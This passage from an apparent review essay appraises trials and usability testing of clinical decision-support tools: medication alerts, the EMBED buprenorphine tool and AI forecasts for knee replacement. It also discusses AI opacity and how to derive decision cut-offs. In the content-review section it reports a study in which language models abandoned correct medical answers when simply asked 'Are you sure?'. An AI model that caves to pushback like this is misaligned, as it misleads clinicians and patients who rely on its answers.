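The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from involving prescribers, because the team changed many things at once, relied heavily on existing research about warnings, and gave prescribers some information that the old warnings had left out. Good comparisons of this kind are also rare. Marcilly, Ammenwerth and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems*, compiled 60 design principles and could match 45 of them to known flaws in real systems. They note that usability research tends to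 report only flaws, so it provides better evidence of the damage from breaking a principle than of the benefit of following one.

Another US team built a tool for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Emergency physicians often use a scoring website to decide whether a patient needs no further test, a D-dimer blood test, or a CT scan. The team analysed how physicians worked, held design sessions and focus groups, and designed PE-Dx to run inside the electronic record. It fills in part of the scores and recommends one of the three options. In a simulation with 32 physicians, the average time per case fell from 117 seconds with the website to 96 with PE-Dx. More of their decisions matched the guidelines, but their confidence was about 80 out of 100 with both tools. Everyone used the website first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

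*Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* (Martínez-Serrano, Ruiz-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent simulation testing a phone app that calculates emergency drug doses for children. Three paediatricians, two paediatric nurses, a pharmacist and an IT specialist created the app, and five intensive care nurses tried the prototype. The researchers then randomly assigned 105 nurses from six Spanish hospitals to use either the app or their usual methods while resuscitating a manikin representing a one-year-old.

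| Tool | People and tasks | Compared with | Errors without the new tool | Errors with the new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication warnings | 20 prescribers, 3 cases | The previous warnings | Median of 4 out of 11 | Median of 2 out of 11 |
| PE-Dx | 32 emergency physicians, 5 cases with each tool | A scoring website | 16% of decisions | 6% of decisions |
| Children's dosing app | 105 nurses, 5 doses each | Tables, calculators or no aid | 51.5% of doses | 26.4% of doses |

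In the dosing trial, any deviation from the correct dose counted as an error. Errors of 25% or more, which are more likely to matter, fell from 18.5% of doses to 5.7%. But the comparison was with nurses who had no app, so the result shows the value of a calculator more than the value of the team's design process.

A simulation's results also depend on which decisions it counts as correct. In the planned trial described in *Aggregating Patient Safety and Status Information in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians will decide whether intensive care patients can safely get out of bed, and they will score a point whenever they agree with the tool's recommendation, so a clinician who follows the tool blindly will get a perfect score. Guidelines can also be a poor standard for scoring. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found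 mostly better prescribing. In one study, however, surgical site infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, though a simulation would have counted every shortened course as correct.

### Usability rules for medical devices

Regulators expect makers of many medical devices to run tests like these before selling the devices. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA asks makers to identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, including compromised care. The maker then tests the final design on those tasks under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants should resemble the real users, not work for the company, and get no more training than real users would. Observers record errors and near misses, and ask participants afterwards what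 went wrong. There is no pass mark, but the maker has to fix each remaining problem or explain why it is acceptable.

The international standard IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, sets out a process in which makers describe the users and the setting, work out which errors in use could cause harm, test and revise early versions, and then test the finished interface on the riskiest scenarios. It doesn't specify how many participants the tests need.

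Fifteen people are enough to find fairly common problems, but rare errors in a model's output need a different kind of test. The "Cancel" button in the prescribing study misled 2 of 20 people. At that rate, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 15 testers will run into the flaw.

For an AI decision aid on knee replacement that counts as a device, patients and surgeons would probably be separate user groups, so the company would need at least 15 of each. It would have to show that patients could understand the forecast correctly, but not that they had influenced what the tool predicts or that anyone would use it.

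Many tools fall outside these rules because US law exempts some software for clinicians. A tool's status can also be unclear for years. The Spanish team finished the dosing app in 2024, and in March 2026 the country's medicines agency was still reviewing how to classify it. In the meantime, only health professionals and researchers have access to the app.

Hospitals can do their own testing on a smaller scale. In *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing*, Lee, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested three alerts on 12 clinicians, in four waves of three, and revised the alerts between waves. Task completion rose from 66.7% (two of three clinicians) in the first wave to 100% (all three) in the last.

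The changes to the alerts are more informative than the scores. One alert warned against prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. A participant objected that it implied the clinician had made a wrong decision, and the team adopted the participant's alternative wording, which suggested that a diagnosis was missing. Clinicians also liked a button in the alert that let them add another diagnosis, such as an ear infection, to justify the antibiotic. These features are polite and convenient, and they help when a clinician has forgotten to record a diagnosis, but they may also make it easier to give an antibiotic to a child who doesn't need one. Only prescribing data could show which effect is larger, and the usability test didn't include any.

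### How physicians shaped EMBED

Buprenorphine reduces craving and withdrawal in people with opioid addiction and lowers their risk of dying. In an earlier trial, 78% of patients who received it in the emergency department were still in treatment a month later, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Few emergency physicians were prescribing it, partly because they found it unfamiliar and complicated. The EMBED team set out to make prescribing it easier.

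Ray, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support System for Emergency Department–Initiated Buprenorphine*, describe the design process at one large urban hospital. Researchers shadowed physicians, interviewed staff, including addiction counsellors, and then showed five successive prototypes to 26 physicians. Physicians disliked the first, a pop-up that led through six screens, because it could appear at the wrong moment and they would then dismiss it. In later versions, physicians opened the tool themselves, chose a treatment from columns on a single screen, and could get help with diagnosis or with judging the severity of withdrawal. The software then filled in the orders, notes, prescription and referral. In the final round, every participant thought the tool was easy to learn without training.

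Removing the pop-up was a reasonable response to physicians' feedback, but they then had to remember to use the tool, and Van de Velde and colleagues found that advice on request works less well than automatic advice. Users can correctly identify a feature as annoying without knowing what effect removing it will have.

Staff also mentioned problems that better screen design could not solve. Some said that treating addiction was the job of the hospital's substance abuse programme, and that patients were rarely at the right stage of withdrawal to start the drug. The researchers recorded these comments in the needs assessment, months before the trial.

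*Interrupted Time Series of User‐centered Clinical Decision Support Implementation* (Holland, Nath and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot at a single hospital in which clinicians gave the tool a usability score of 82 out of 100, where anything above 70 is acceptable. But physicians opened it for only about 7% of eligible patients. Emails and lectures had little effect, so a researcher began giving five-minute lessons in the department. The share of patients who started buprenorphine rose from 3.5% to 6.6%. The increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the growing number of physicians with the waiver that US law then required for prescribing the drug to take home.

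The PE-Dx team had a similar experience when a hospital added the tool to its emergency records after the simulation. *Usability of a Human Factors-based Clinical Decision Support in the Emergency Department*, a University of Wisconsin summary of the follow-up survey, reports that physicians still rated the tool as highly usable but rarely used it, in particular because it didn't fit into their workflow.

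### The EMBED trial

The full trial ran from November 2019 to May 2021 in 18 clusters of one or two emergency departments each, across five US health systems. Melnick, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *User centered clinical decision support to implement initiation of buprenorphine*, randomly assigned each cluster to the tool or to usual care. They used electronic records to identify 5,047 patients with opioid addiction, treated by 599 physicians.

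| Outcome | With EMBED | Usual care | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who started buprenorphine | 347 of 2,787 (12.5%) | 271 of 2,260 (12.0%) | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.43) |
| Physicians who started it at least once | 151 of 340 (44.4%) | 88 of 259 (34.0%) | 1.83 (1.16 to 2.89) |

If departments with the tool had treated patients at the usual-care rate, about 334 patients would have started buprenorphine, only 13 fewer than did. But the result is imprecise because the trial had only 18 clusters and departments varied. With a usual-care rate of 12.0%, the confidence interval corresponds to rates from about 8% to 25% with the tool. The trial found no sign of a benefit for patients, but it didn't rule out a large one.

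The result for physicians is clearer, but the "at least once" measure counts a physician who treated one patient in 18 months the same as one who treated ten. Dividing patients by physicians gives roughly 2.3 treated patients per prescribing physician with the tool and 3.1 without it. So the tool may have led more physicians to try buprenorphine without making them regular prescribers. The usual-care departments had also received education about addiction and buprenorphine, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

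Use was low again. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *EMBED Publishes Results From Study of Buprenorphine Initiation in Emergency Departments* (2022), physicians opened the tool for 261 of the 2,787 eligible patients, or about 9%. They ordered buprenorphine for 161 of those 261 (62%), compared with 12.5% of patients overall. Physicians probably opened the tool mainly for patients they already meant to treat. If it had caused most of the 161 orders, departments with the tool should have treated far more patients than those without it, and they didn't.

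### Obstacles outside the software

For *Implementation strategies to address the determinants of adoption, implementation, and maintenance*, Simpson, Ritger and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 clinicians from departments that had the tool, to find out what affected its use. The clinicians mostly talked about their workplaces. A physician at one hospital said that when a patient asked for buprenorphine, staff thought the department didn't offer it. The physician put this down partly to the treatment being uncommon there and partly to judgement of people with addiction. Another physician at the same hospital said that only one colleague used the tool routinely, and that neither of them knew enough to lead the others.

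Departments did better when a respected colleague promoted the treatment and answered questions. One such colleague encouraged physicians by emailing them when patients they had started on buprenorphine were still in treatment months later. The strongest outside influence was whether patients had somewhere to get follow-up care. Emergency departments usually prescribe only a few days' supply, and some physicians saw no point in starting a treatment that nobody would continue. The tool could generate a referral but couldn't make more clinic appointments available.

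The clinicians Simpson and colleagues interviewed didn't blame the tool, but all of them had been willing to use it, so the interviews leave out anyone who disliked it or never noticed it. Some obstacles were technical. The tool had been designed at one hospital and suited that hospital. One health system used different record software from the one on which the team had built the tool, so its IT staff had to start from scratch.

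The eSPEED trial, an earlier embolism project, suggests that the setting in which a tool is used matters. It gave physicians a tool for deciding which patients with a clot could safely go home. *Sustainability of a Clinical Decision Support Intervention for Outpatient Care* explains that the health system already had ready access to medication and prompt follow-up, and that a colleague in each department taught physicians to use the tool, promoted it and gave feedback. HealthDay (2018) reports that the share of patients sent home rose from 17.4% to 28% in departments with the tool and went from 15.1% to 14.5% in the others. Return visits and serious complications did not increase. The researchers had not assigned departments at random, and according to I.M. Matters (2018), they cautioned that they couldn't tell which part of the programme had worked. The colleagues' support may have contributed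 more than the software.

EMBED suggests to me that user-centred design can remove obstacles inside the software, such as a confusing screen or twenty minutes of paperwork, but leave those outside it in place. Developers can find the outside obstacles by talking to users, as the EMBED team did, but someone still has to deal with them. This fits Kouri and colleagues' finding that clinicians used decision support more when its developers had also tackled other barriers to the recommended care.

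### What EMBED means for patients and for AI

EMBED did not use machine learning. It followed an established protocol that physicians could read and question, so the trial can't show how they would treat advice they couldn't check. One physician interviewed felt comfortable with the tool because experts had made it and because "it's in the EHR, it's gotta be okay" (EHR means electronic health record). That trust was justified for a sound protocol, but the same physician might extend it to a flawed model in the EHR.

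The trial also did not test patient involvement. Ray and colleagues list physicians, administrators, IT leaders and addiction counsellors as participants in the design, but no patients. Patients could have helped with the tool's prompts, which were meant to help physicians motivate patients to accept treatment. Holland and colleagues mention reasons patients refuse, such as stigma and the belief that someone on buprenorphine isn't truly drug-free. Patients could also have told the team early on how hard it was to get an appointment at an addiction clinic, which might have led the team to focus less on screens and more on referrals. It is unclear whether that would have raised the treatment rate.

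Patients also face different obstacles than physicians do. To use a decision aid about knee replacement, they need someone to send it to them, time to read it, and a surgeon willing to discuss it. A patient might understand the forecast perfectly and choose surgery, then find that the local health purchaser won't pay for a referral because of their Oxford Knee Score.

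## Trials of knee-replacement decision aids, with and without AI

*Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis* (Wang, Stefanski and colleagues, 2026) covers 69 studies of how patients and clinicians choose treatment for the condition, including 23 randomised trials. Six trials published since 2021 are similar enough to compare. They tested a printed aid that patients received before seeing the surgeon, a booklet for use during the consultation, an app based on a clinical guideline, and two machine-learning tools that predict the result of surgery.

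### What "decision quality" measures

Most of these trials used the Decision Quality Instrument, a questionnaire for people with hip or knee osteoarthritis. One part tests knowledge, such as how many people in 100 have less pain after surgery. Another records which treatment the patient wants, so that researchers can check whether they got it. A third covers the consultation, including whether the clinician offered a choice and how much they discussed the reasons for and against surgery.

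Each team built its main score differently. In the Australian trial, a high-quality decision meant that the patient knew the likely outcomes of surgery and chose a treatment that fitted their goals. The Danish trial required good knowledge and a match between the treatment patients wanted and the one they had received six months later. The German trial also combined knowledge with a match, but between patients' preferences and the surgeon's recommendation. The Texas trials took their main score only from the questions about the consultation, so it measures how patients remember the conversation.

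### Two paper aids made with patients

Karunaratne, Horsley and colleagues (2025) describe the Australian aid as co-designed in *A Codesigned Patient Decision Aid Supports the Decision Quality of Patients*. They randomly assigned 216 patients to standard care, with or without the printed aid, before the patients saw a surgeon. The trial excluded anyone who had used another decision aid in the previous year, according to its registry entry, MedPath's *Analysing and Investigating Decision-Making Effectiveness*.

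Two weeks after the consultation, patients with the aid had 3.72 times the odds of having made a high-quality decision (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 7.83). If 30% of patients made such a decision with standard care, about 61% would with the aid. Patients with the aid also felt better informed and less conflicted, but they chose surgery about as often as patients without it and were no more satisfied. One in five patients did not provide the main outcome, so the results may be somewhat biased.

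The Danish trial had a different result. Pedersen and colleagues developed booklets on hip and knee replacement with focus groups of patients and surgeons, then tested them in face-to-face interviews. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to use the booklets in consultations, after three hours of training, or to consult as usual. Among 581 patients, 43% made a good decision with the booklet and 44% without it (relative risk 0.9, interval 0.7 to 1.2). In both groups, 58% were well informed. Consultations with the booklet took 3.9 minutes longer.

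Patients helped make both aids, but only one improved decisions. Timing may be one reason. The Australian patients received their aid before the appointment, while the Danish patients saw theirs only as the surgeon talked them through it. The Danish patients had usually spent a long time in treatment with GPs and physiotherapists before referral, and many arrived wanting surgery. Surgeons in both groups of the Danish trial were also told to give patients standard information about joint replacement, which would have narrowed any difference in knowledge.

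Some Danish patients struggled to understand what the booklet was for, even though the team had tested it. A field test with people who had never seen the booklet might have revealed this before the trial.

Surgeons with the booklet scheduled 65% of their patients for surgery, compared with 87% in the usual-care group. By six months, 79% of the booklet group and 88% of the usual-care group had had an operation, a difference that could be due to chance. The surgeons enrolled their own patients and knew which group they were in. Knee patients in the booklet group rated their health at a median of 65 out of 100, compared with 50 in the other group, so they may have needed surgery less to begin with. Pedersen and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, which seems right.

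### A digital aid without machine learning

The German tool EKIT shows that a digital aid can be both personal and transparent. Patients enter their symptoms, past treatments and goals on a tablet. During the consultation, the surgeon and patient see how severe the condition is and how far it meets a guideline's criteria for knee replacement, and either can check the result against those criteria.

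*Evaluation of a Digital Decision Aid for Knee Replacement Surgery* (2024) reports results from 1,055 patients at ten German centres. All the centres began with their usual consultations and switched to the tool at different times. Decision quality was good for 86.0% of patients with the tool and 67.4% without it (relative risk 1.24, interval 1.15 to 1.33). The high figure without the tool is less surprising because a surgeon who recommends surgery to a patient who wants it meets half of the definition of good decision quality.

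The committee that funded the project reviewed it in *Beschluss des Innovationsausschusses beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss* (2026). It noted that the centres tended to do many knee replacements and already used standardised patient information, and that the great majority of patients preferred surgery. Satisfaction was high in both groups, with no relevant difference. The committee concluded that the tool had improved decisions, but that there was still no concrete plan for introducing it into routine care.

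### The Texas trials

Joint Insights, OM1's AI decision aid, has the least documented patient involvement of the tools whose development the trial reports describe. Surgeons guided its educational content, and the clinical team tested it before use. In both trials, the control group received only the education module, without the preference questions or the personal forecast.

In their 2021 trial, Jayakumar and colleagues analysed 129 patients. The decision quality score was 68.9 out of 100 with the full tool and 48.8 with education alone. In their 2025 trial, with 201 patients, the scores were 84.4 with the full tool and 71.4 without it, a difference of 13.0 points (interval 5.2 to 20.3). Among patients with the full tool, 62% gave the consultation the maximum score, compared with 39% of the others, and 91% received the treatment they wanted, compared with 76%.

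Control patients, who had only the education module, scored 22.6 points higher in the second trial than in the first, although the clinic, module and questions were the same. They also scored slightly higher than patients with the full AI tool had in 2021. Something other than the tool must have changed, perhaps the way the surgeons ran their consultations, and its effect was larger than the tool's effect in either trial.

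The surgeons could also have affected the comparison within each trial, because they knew which patients had the full tool and the score depends on what they discussed with each patient. Two of the researchers, Jayakumar and Kevin Bozic, co-developed the tool, and Bozic was one of the two surgeons in the 2025 trial. Neither has a personal financial interest in the tool, but their university has a royalty agreement with OM1. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the surgeons may have engaged differently with the two groups.

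### The difference in knee function

The 2025 trial also reported a large health benefit. Six to nine months after the consultation, patients given the full tool scored 69.5 out of 100 for knee health, compared with 47.0 for those given education alone.

The two groups began with almost the same knee scores, at 37.9 and 36.5, and the analysis adjusted for these scores. They were also similar in weight, mental health and how long they had been in pain. Education differed more. In the full-tool group, 15% had a college education and 28% had an advanced degree, compared with 39% and 14% in the control group. That difference seems unlikely to explain the 22-point gap in knee health.

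Surgery doesn't explain the gap either. About 10 more patients in every 100 had a knee replaced in the full-tool group. To account for the whole gap, each extra operation would have had to add more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Jayakumar and colleagues also found that patients in this group did about equally well with and without surgery. About 76 people in the group improved by around 30 points without an operation, while patients in the control group, who could use the same physiotherapy and weight-loss services, improved by about 10.

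Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the tool made patients more engaged, more realistic about what to expect and more likely to stick to their treatment. This is possible, but other evidence points to a much smaller effect:

- At three months, knee scores in the 2025 trial were about the same in the two groups (51.4 and 48.3).
- In the 2021 trial, the same tool led to an extra improvement of only 4.9 points after four to six months.
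- In a US trial of other decision aids, well-informed decisions that matched patients' wishes predicted only small improvements for the 562 patients with knee osteoarthritis, according to Mass General's *Shared Decision-Making Tied to Better Outcomes in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*.
- A Canadian online aid with individual estimates, which Bansback, Trenaman and colleagues (2019) describe in *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, improved decision quality but had no clear effect on regret, satisfaction or quality of life, as Jayakumar and colleagues themselves report.

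Patients rated their own knees and knew which group they were in, so those who received a personal forecast may have answered more hopefully. Missing data are unlikely to explain the effect, because nearly all the analysed patients gave a score at the last follow-up. The size of the effect needs confirming in another clinic before anyone treats it as a benefit of the tool.

### Surgery and harm

In each Texas trial, a larger share of patients had surgery with the full tool than with education alone (23% versus 12% in 2021, and 24.8% versus 15.0% in 2025), but neither difference was statistically significant. In the two trials combined, 41 of 170 patients with the full tool had surgery (24%), compared with 22 of 160 with education alone (14%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 19 percentage points, so the tool probably led more patients to have surgery.

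More patients had surgery with the full tool than in the control group in the 2025 trial, but this isn't necessarily a bad result. With the full tool, 24 patients wanted surgery and 25 had it, while in the control group 19 wanted it and 15 had it. However, the tool gives personal estimates only for surgery, which could make surgery seem the more certain option. If about one in five knee replacements brings no meaningful improvement, about two of the ten extra operations would not have helped.

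Other aids have not had a consistent effect on surgery rates. Jayakumar and colleagues cite some studies that linked aids to more operations and others in which patients with an aid tended to choose more conservative treatment.

Both Texas trials reported no harms, but with 170 people the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. A more relevant harm would be a wrong forecast that led someone to have surgery, or to refuse it. Neither trial tested whether the forecasts came true, and 41 operations would be too few to show much. None of the six trials deliberately gave people a wrong estimate to see whether they would follow it. Jayakumar and colleagues add that no peer-reviewed article describes how the model was developed and validated, so outsiders have little besides the overall accuracy figures to judge it by.

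Of the Texas team's measures, regret comes closest to showing whether patients made a bad decision. After six to nine months, regret was lower with the full tool (18.2 compared with 27.2 out of 100), but patients whose knees felt better would also regret their decisions less, so this result may have the same problems as the knee scores.

A Danish trial had a more suitable design. Kastrup, Bjerregaard and colleagues (2023), in *An AI-based patient-specific clinical decision support system for OA patients choosing surgery*, set out to test ERVIN.2, which forecasts pain, function and quality of life with and without surgery. The trial's main outcome was the patient's hip or knee score a year later. The researchers wanted to know whether the tool could involve patients more without damaging their health, so they chose a non-inferiority design, which tests whether one form of care is worse than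 another by more than a set margin. Patients also sat on the national group that recommended the outcomes the tool predicts, an unusually early stage for them to have a say. The registry entry, trials.co's *RCT Measuring the Effect of the ERVIN Software*, lists the trial as completed in December 2022, but no results seem to have appeared.

### A forecast on its own

The SMART Choice trial comes closest to testing a forecast by itself. The Australian tool uses machine learning and logistic regression to predict how much a person's quality of life will improve after a knee replacement. Its developers intended patients to use it without a clinician (Zhou, Weeden and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating willingness for surgery using the SMART Choice (Knee) patient prognostic tool*). The trial report describes no role for patients in designing the tool.

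In *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*, Zhou, Patten and colleagues (2024) asked 211 people to enter the same information on a website. Half then saw a score from 1 to 10, with lower scores meaning a lower chance of improvement. The others saw no score and received usual care. Participants did not know that the study was about a prediction tool.

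The main outcome was willingness to have surgery, measured six months later. After adjusting for willingness at the start (61.0% in the forecast group and 69.8% in the others), the odds ratio was 0.85 (interval 0.42 to 1.71). Without the adjustment it was 0.68, and neither result was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many people had surgery or record any measure of harm.

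Most answers on the decision quality questionnaire were also similar. This is unsurprising, because many of the questions are about what clinicians discussed, and no clinician was involved in using the tool. The answers differed on which treatment people wanted. Of those who had seen a forecast, 10.5% were unsure, compared with 25.5% of the others, and 45.7% wanted to avoid surgery, compared with 24.5%. The difference in wanting to avoid surgery was no longer significant after adjustment.

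Follow-up interviews suggest that some participants may have misunderstood the score and been swayed in the opposite direction from the one intended. This is worrying because the group had become more certain, and people who have misread a forecast may be worse off than people who are still undecided. A small user test that asked ten people what a score of 2 meant could have caught the problem.

The trial probably underestimates how much a forecast could help patients closer to surgery. Nearly 90% of participants came through a health insurer's newsletter, and they generally had milder symptoms than those recruited from a hospital waiting list.

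### What the trials cannot separate

| Trial | Users' part in the design | Compared with | Decision quality | Surgery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karunaratne and colleagues, printed aid | Co-designed | Standard care | Odds ratio 3.72 for a high-quality decision | No difference in choosing it | No figure given |
| Pedersen and colleagues, booklet used in the consultation | Focus groups, then interviews | Usual consultation | 43% v 44% | 79% v 88% | No figure given |
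| *Evaluation of a Digital Decision Aid for Knee Replacement Surgery*, guideline app | Not stated | Each centre's usual consultation | 86.0% v 67.4% | No figure given | No figure given |
| Jayakumar and colleagues, 2021, AI aid | Testing in the clinic by the clinical team | Education module | 68.9 v 48.8 points | 23% v 12% | None in either group |
| Jayakumar and colleagues, 2025, AI aid | Same tool | Education module | 84.4 v 71.4 points | 24.8% v 15.0% | None in either group |
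| Zhou and colleagues, AI forecast | None described | Usual care, no forecast | Little difference | No figure given | No figure given |

The Texas trials tested the preference questions and the forecast together, so they can't show which one helped. They also included a joint review of the report, which gave the surgeon a reason to talk about the patient's wishes. The German result suggests that an aid can improve decisions without machine learning, by asking about goals and organising the conversation. The SMART Choice result suggests that a forecast has less effect when nobody discusses it with the patient. These are only rough indications, because the trials differed in their patients and in how they scored decisions.

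A better trial would randomly assign patients to education alone, education with the preference questions, education with the forecast, or all three. It would need to be larger than the 2025 trial, which had about 100 patients in each group, enough to detect the effect of the whole package. If the questions and the forecast each contributed half of that effect, detecting either one would take about four times as many people.

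The effect of co-design is just as hard to separate from the effect of the content. The control group in the Australian trial had no decision aid, so a clear leaflet written by clinicians alone might have worked as well as the co-designed aid. Testing this would require comparing two leaflets based on the same evidence, one designed with patients and one without, as in the British trial of information about pain-relief pumps. The AI tool also improved the main score in its trial with little sign of patient involvement, while the Danish booklet did not improve decisions despite its focus groups. The six trials differ too much to tell us much about whether involvement works, but they do show that it doesn't guarantee a better result.

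### Using the AI tool in a second clinic

The Texas team also introduced Joint Insights at a clinic in San Antonio. Bozic, Tsevat and colleagues describe interviews with patients and staff in *Incorporating Patient-Reported Outcomes into Shared Decision Making with Patients with Osteoarthritis*, their report to the US agency that funded the work. The team enrolled 25 patients before the clinic introduced the tool and 25 afterwards.

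Before the change, patients said that clinicians rarely discussed rehabilitation and other treatments besides surgery. Afterwards, they said that clinicians explained all the options and that the tool helped them ask questions. They wanted more time to read the material and suggested entering their information before the visit, which would have saved the clinic time. Users could have raised both points during development.

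Clinicians found the scores useful for preparing but doubted how much the tool added, as they generally thought they were already meeting patients' needs. They said the main obstacles to continued use were lack of time and dedicated staff. Their limited understanding of the algorithm also made it hard to discuss the scores with patients. In the trials, surgeons explained the forecasts, and one of them had helped develop the tool. Surgeons elsewhere may struggle to explain a patient's forecast.

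Some clinicians thought the score could help them legally when it agreed with their treatment decision. If so, they would also have a reason to avoid disagreeing with it.

Connecting the tool to patients' records took much longer than planned because the IT staff were busy with the pandemic, several of them left, and the state required a security assessment. The team therefore ran the whole 2025 trial with separate software, which added work for the researchers. By December 2024 the connection at the Austin clinic was ready, and the clinic expected to start using it in early 2025 if its leadership approved.

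Developers don't always track how often surgeons use a tool. An earlier version of the Danish tool, ERVIN.1, had been available to surgeons at the trial hospital since 2018, but Kastrup and colleagues didn't know how much surgeons used it, because it was not part of the clinic's routine. The Canadian online aid may provide better evidence. Patients helped develop and test it, and Arthritis Research Canada says researchers are now introducing it into routine care across Alberta.

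## Which development steps still work when the tool's reasoning is hidden

The IPDAS process suits a tool with fixed contents that sets out the options and leaves the choice to the patient. Many AI tools instead recommend an option, use reasoning their users can't follow, and produce output that can vary or change after an update. The recommendations and changeable output create problems separate from opacity for developers who want to involve users, and better explanations would not solve them.

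### Three differences from a decision aid

The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support describes software that recommends an option, such as a program that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single course of care (conservative treatment, for example, or referral to a spine surgeon). A tool can recommend an option and still show the basis for it, as the knee reminders for GPs did by linking to the guideline behind each suggestion.

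*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two forms of opacity. In training opacity, experts can't say how the training data produced the model's settings. In inference opacity, they can't say why a particular input leads to a particular output, so they can't tell a patient why her forecast is 68%.

A tool's reasoning can also be hidden for several reasons, which need different remedies. A company may conceal how its model works, users may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the model may be too large for anyone to follow. Publishing how the model works can end the concealment and teaching can help with technical knowledge, but neither makes a model with millions of weights understandable. The Joint Insights knee tool probably has at least two of these problems, because it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees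 and no peer-reviewed article describes how its makers developed it.

The third difference is that a tool built on a language model can give different responses to similar questions, and its performance can change over time (HLTH, *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). Joint Insights should give the same forecast for the same answers until the company changes its model.

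| Tool | Recommends an option | Users can follow the reasoning | Output can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed knee decision aid | No | Yes | Only with a new edition |
| Knee reminders for GPs | Yes | Yes, through the guideline | Only when developers change the rules |
| Joint Insights | No, but it forecasts the result of surgery | No | Only when the company changes the model |
| ADHD chatbot built on GPT-4o | Possibly, depending on the question | No | Between conversations and after updates |

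### Needs assessment

Needs assessment still works almost unchanged, because people can say what decision they face and what they need to make it without understanding the model. With an AI tool, it should also ask what the model should predict. For example, patients in AI-Multiply asked for predictions of quality of life rather than hospital readmission.

A correct forecast can still be a poor basis for a patient's decision. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a model may emphasise an endpoint the patient cares less about, use an irrelevant time horizon, or leave out the burden that treatment puts on work, caring for others and daily independence. For example, two people may both have a 68% chance of a meaningful improvement in their knee score, but if one mainly wants to kneel again and the other to sleep through the night, the forecast may be useful to only one of them.

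Developers need to ask patients which outcome to predict, how far ahead they want to look, and what they want to compare. Before developers chose the training data for Joint Insights, patients deciding between surgery and exercise could have said they needed a forecast for each.

With a language model, developers make part of the equivalent choice when they write its instructions. Di Palma and colleagues warn that a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's perspective, even when the clinical facts are the same. These instructions are ordinary text, so patients can read and criticise them, although they can't predict exactly how the model will respond.

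Some developers want AI to predict patients' preferences as well as their health. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts what patients value. Few of the applications helped people work out their own priorities, and most were theoretical or at the proof-of-concept stage. The needs assessment is the time to ask patients whether they want AI to predict their preferences. Di Palma and colleagues argue that when patients can speak for themselves, a predicted preference should prompt a question rather than settle the decision.

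### Content review

Content review changes the most. Reviewers of a printed aid can read every sentence a patient will see. Joint Insights uses at least nine inputs, which would produce more than 262,000 combinations if each had only four possible values. A chatbot has no fixed set of answers. So reviewers have to check samples of the output, the data, the stated limits and the cut-offs instead.

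Clinicians can often judge a sample of a chatbot's answers one at a time, but a single forecast is harder to judge. A patient who doesn't improve after a 68% forecast may be one of the 32 in 100 who were not expected to. Forecasts should instead be checked for calibration, which means that about 68 of every 100 people given a 68% forecast improve. The published figure of 0.77 for the knee model measures how well it ranks patients, and a model could rank patients well but still overstate everyone's chances.

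Clinicians can still notice patterns that make no medical sense. In one case, a neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Hospitals had usually sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. A doctor who saw a sample of the predictions for these patients would have had good reason to question them, even without understanding the network.

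Reviewers should not rely on the tool to check itself. Di Palma and colleagues describe a test of ten language models on written medical cases. When researchers asked the models "Are you sure?" without adding clinical information, overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Patients can help review the data by spotting who is missing, such as people who never reached a specialist. They can also review the statement of the tool's limits in the usual way, because it is fixed text. A useful statement might include the fact that the model was trained on data from few people under 50. User testing can show whether readers find that fact and understand what it means for them.

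### Working out a cut-off

A cut-off turns a risk into advice, and it contains a judgement about which mistakes are worse. The reasoning is short enough to follow in full. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk p of having an illness. If the patient has it, treatment brings a benefit B. If not, the treatment is needless and does harm H. Treatment is worth it on average when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

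p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the cut-off:

p > H / (H + B)

If a patient thinks needless treatment would do a quarter as much harm as needed treatment would do good, H/B is 1/4 and the risk cut-off for treatment is 20%. Another patient may think the harm and benefit are equally large, so H/B is 1 and the cut-off is 50%. If the model gives both a risk of 35%, the first should accept treatment and the second should decline it. A single cut-off would give one of them the wrong advice, even if both risk estimates are correct.

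The formula can also show the judgement behind an existing cut-off. The model for depression after childbirth that Benda and colleagues discussed with patients recommends a referral above 30%. That cut-off suits someone whose H/B is 3/7, meaning that the harm of a needless referral is a little less than half the benefit of a needed one. A mother who fears that a referral will bring a visit from child protective services may see the harm as much greater, so her cut-off would be higher.

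Few people can put a number on H/B directly. It is easier for them to say how many people they would send to an unnecessary appointment so that one ill person gets help. That number is B/H, so a cut-off of 20% corresponds to accepting up to four needless referrals for each needed one.

For knee surgery, the cut-off is the chance of a meaningful improvement above which a patient would favour an operation, and it depends on how bad they think an operation that doesn't help would be. If they think a failed operation would be as bad as a successful one would be good, their cut-off is 50%, and a forecast of 68% favours surgery. If they think it would be three times as bad, their cut-off is 75%, and the same forecast favours waiting.

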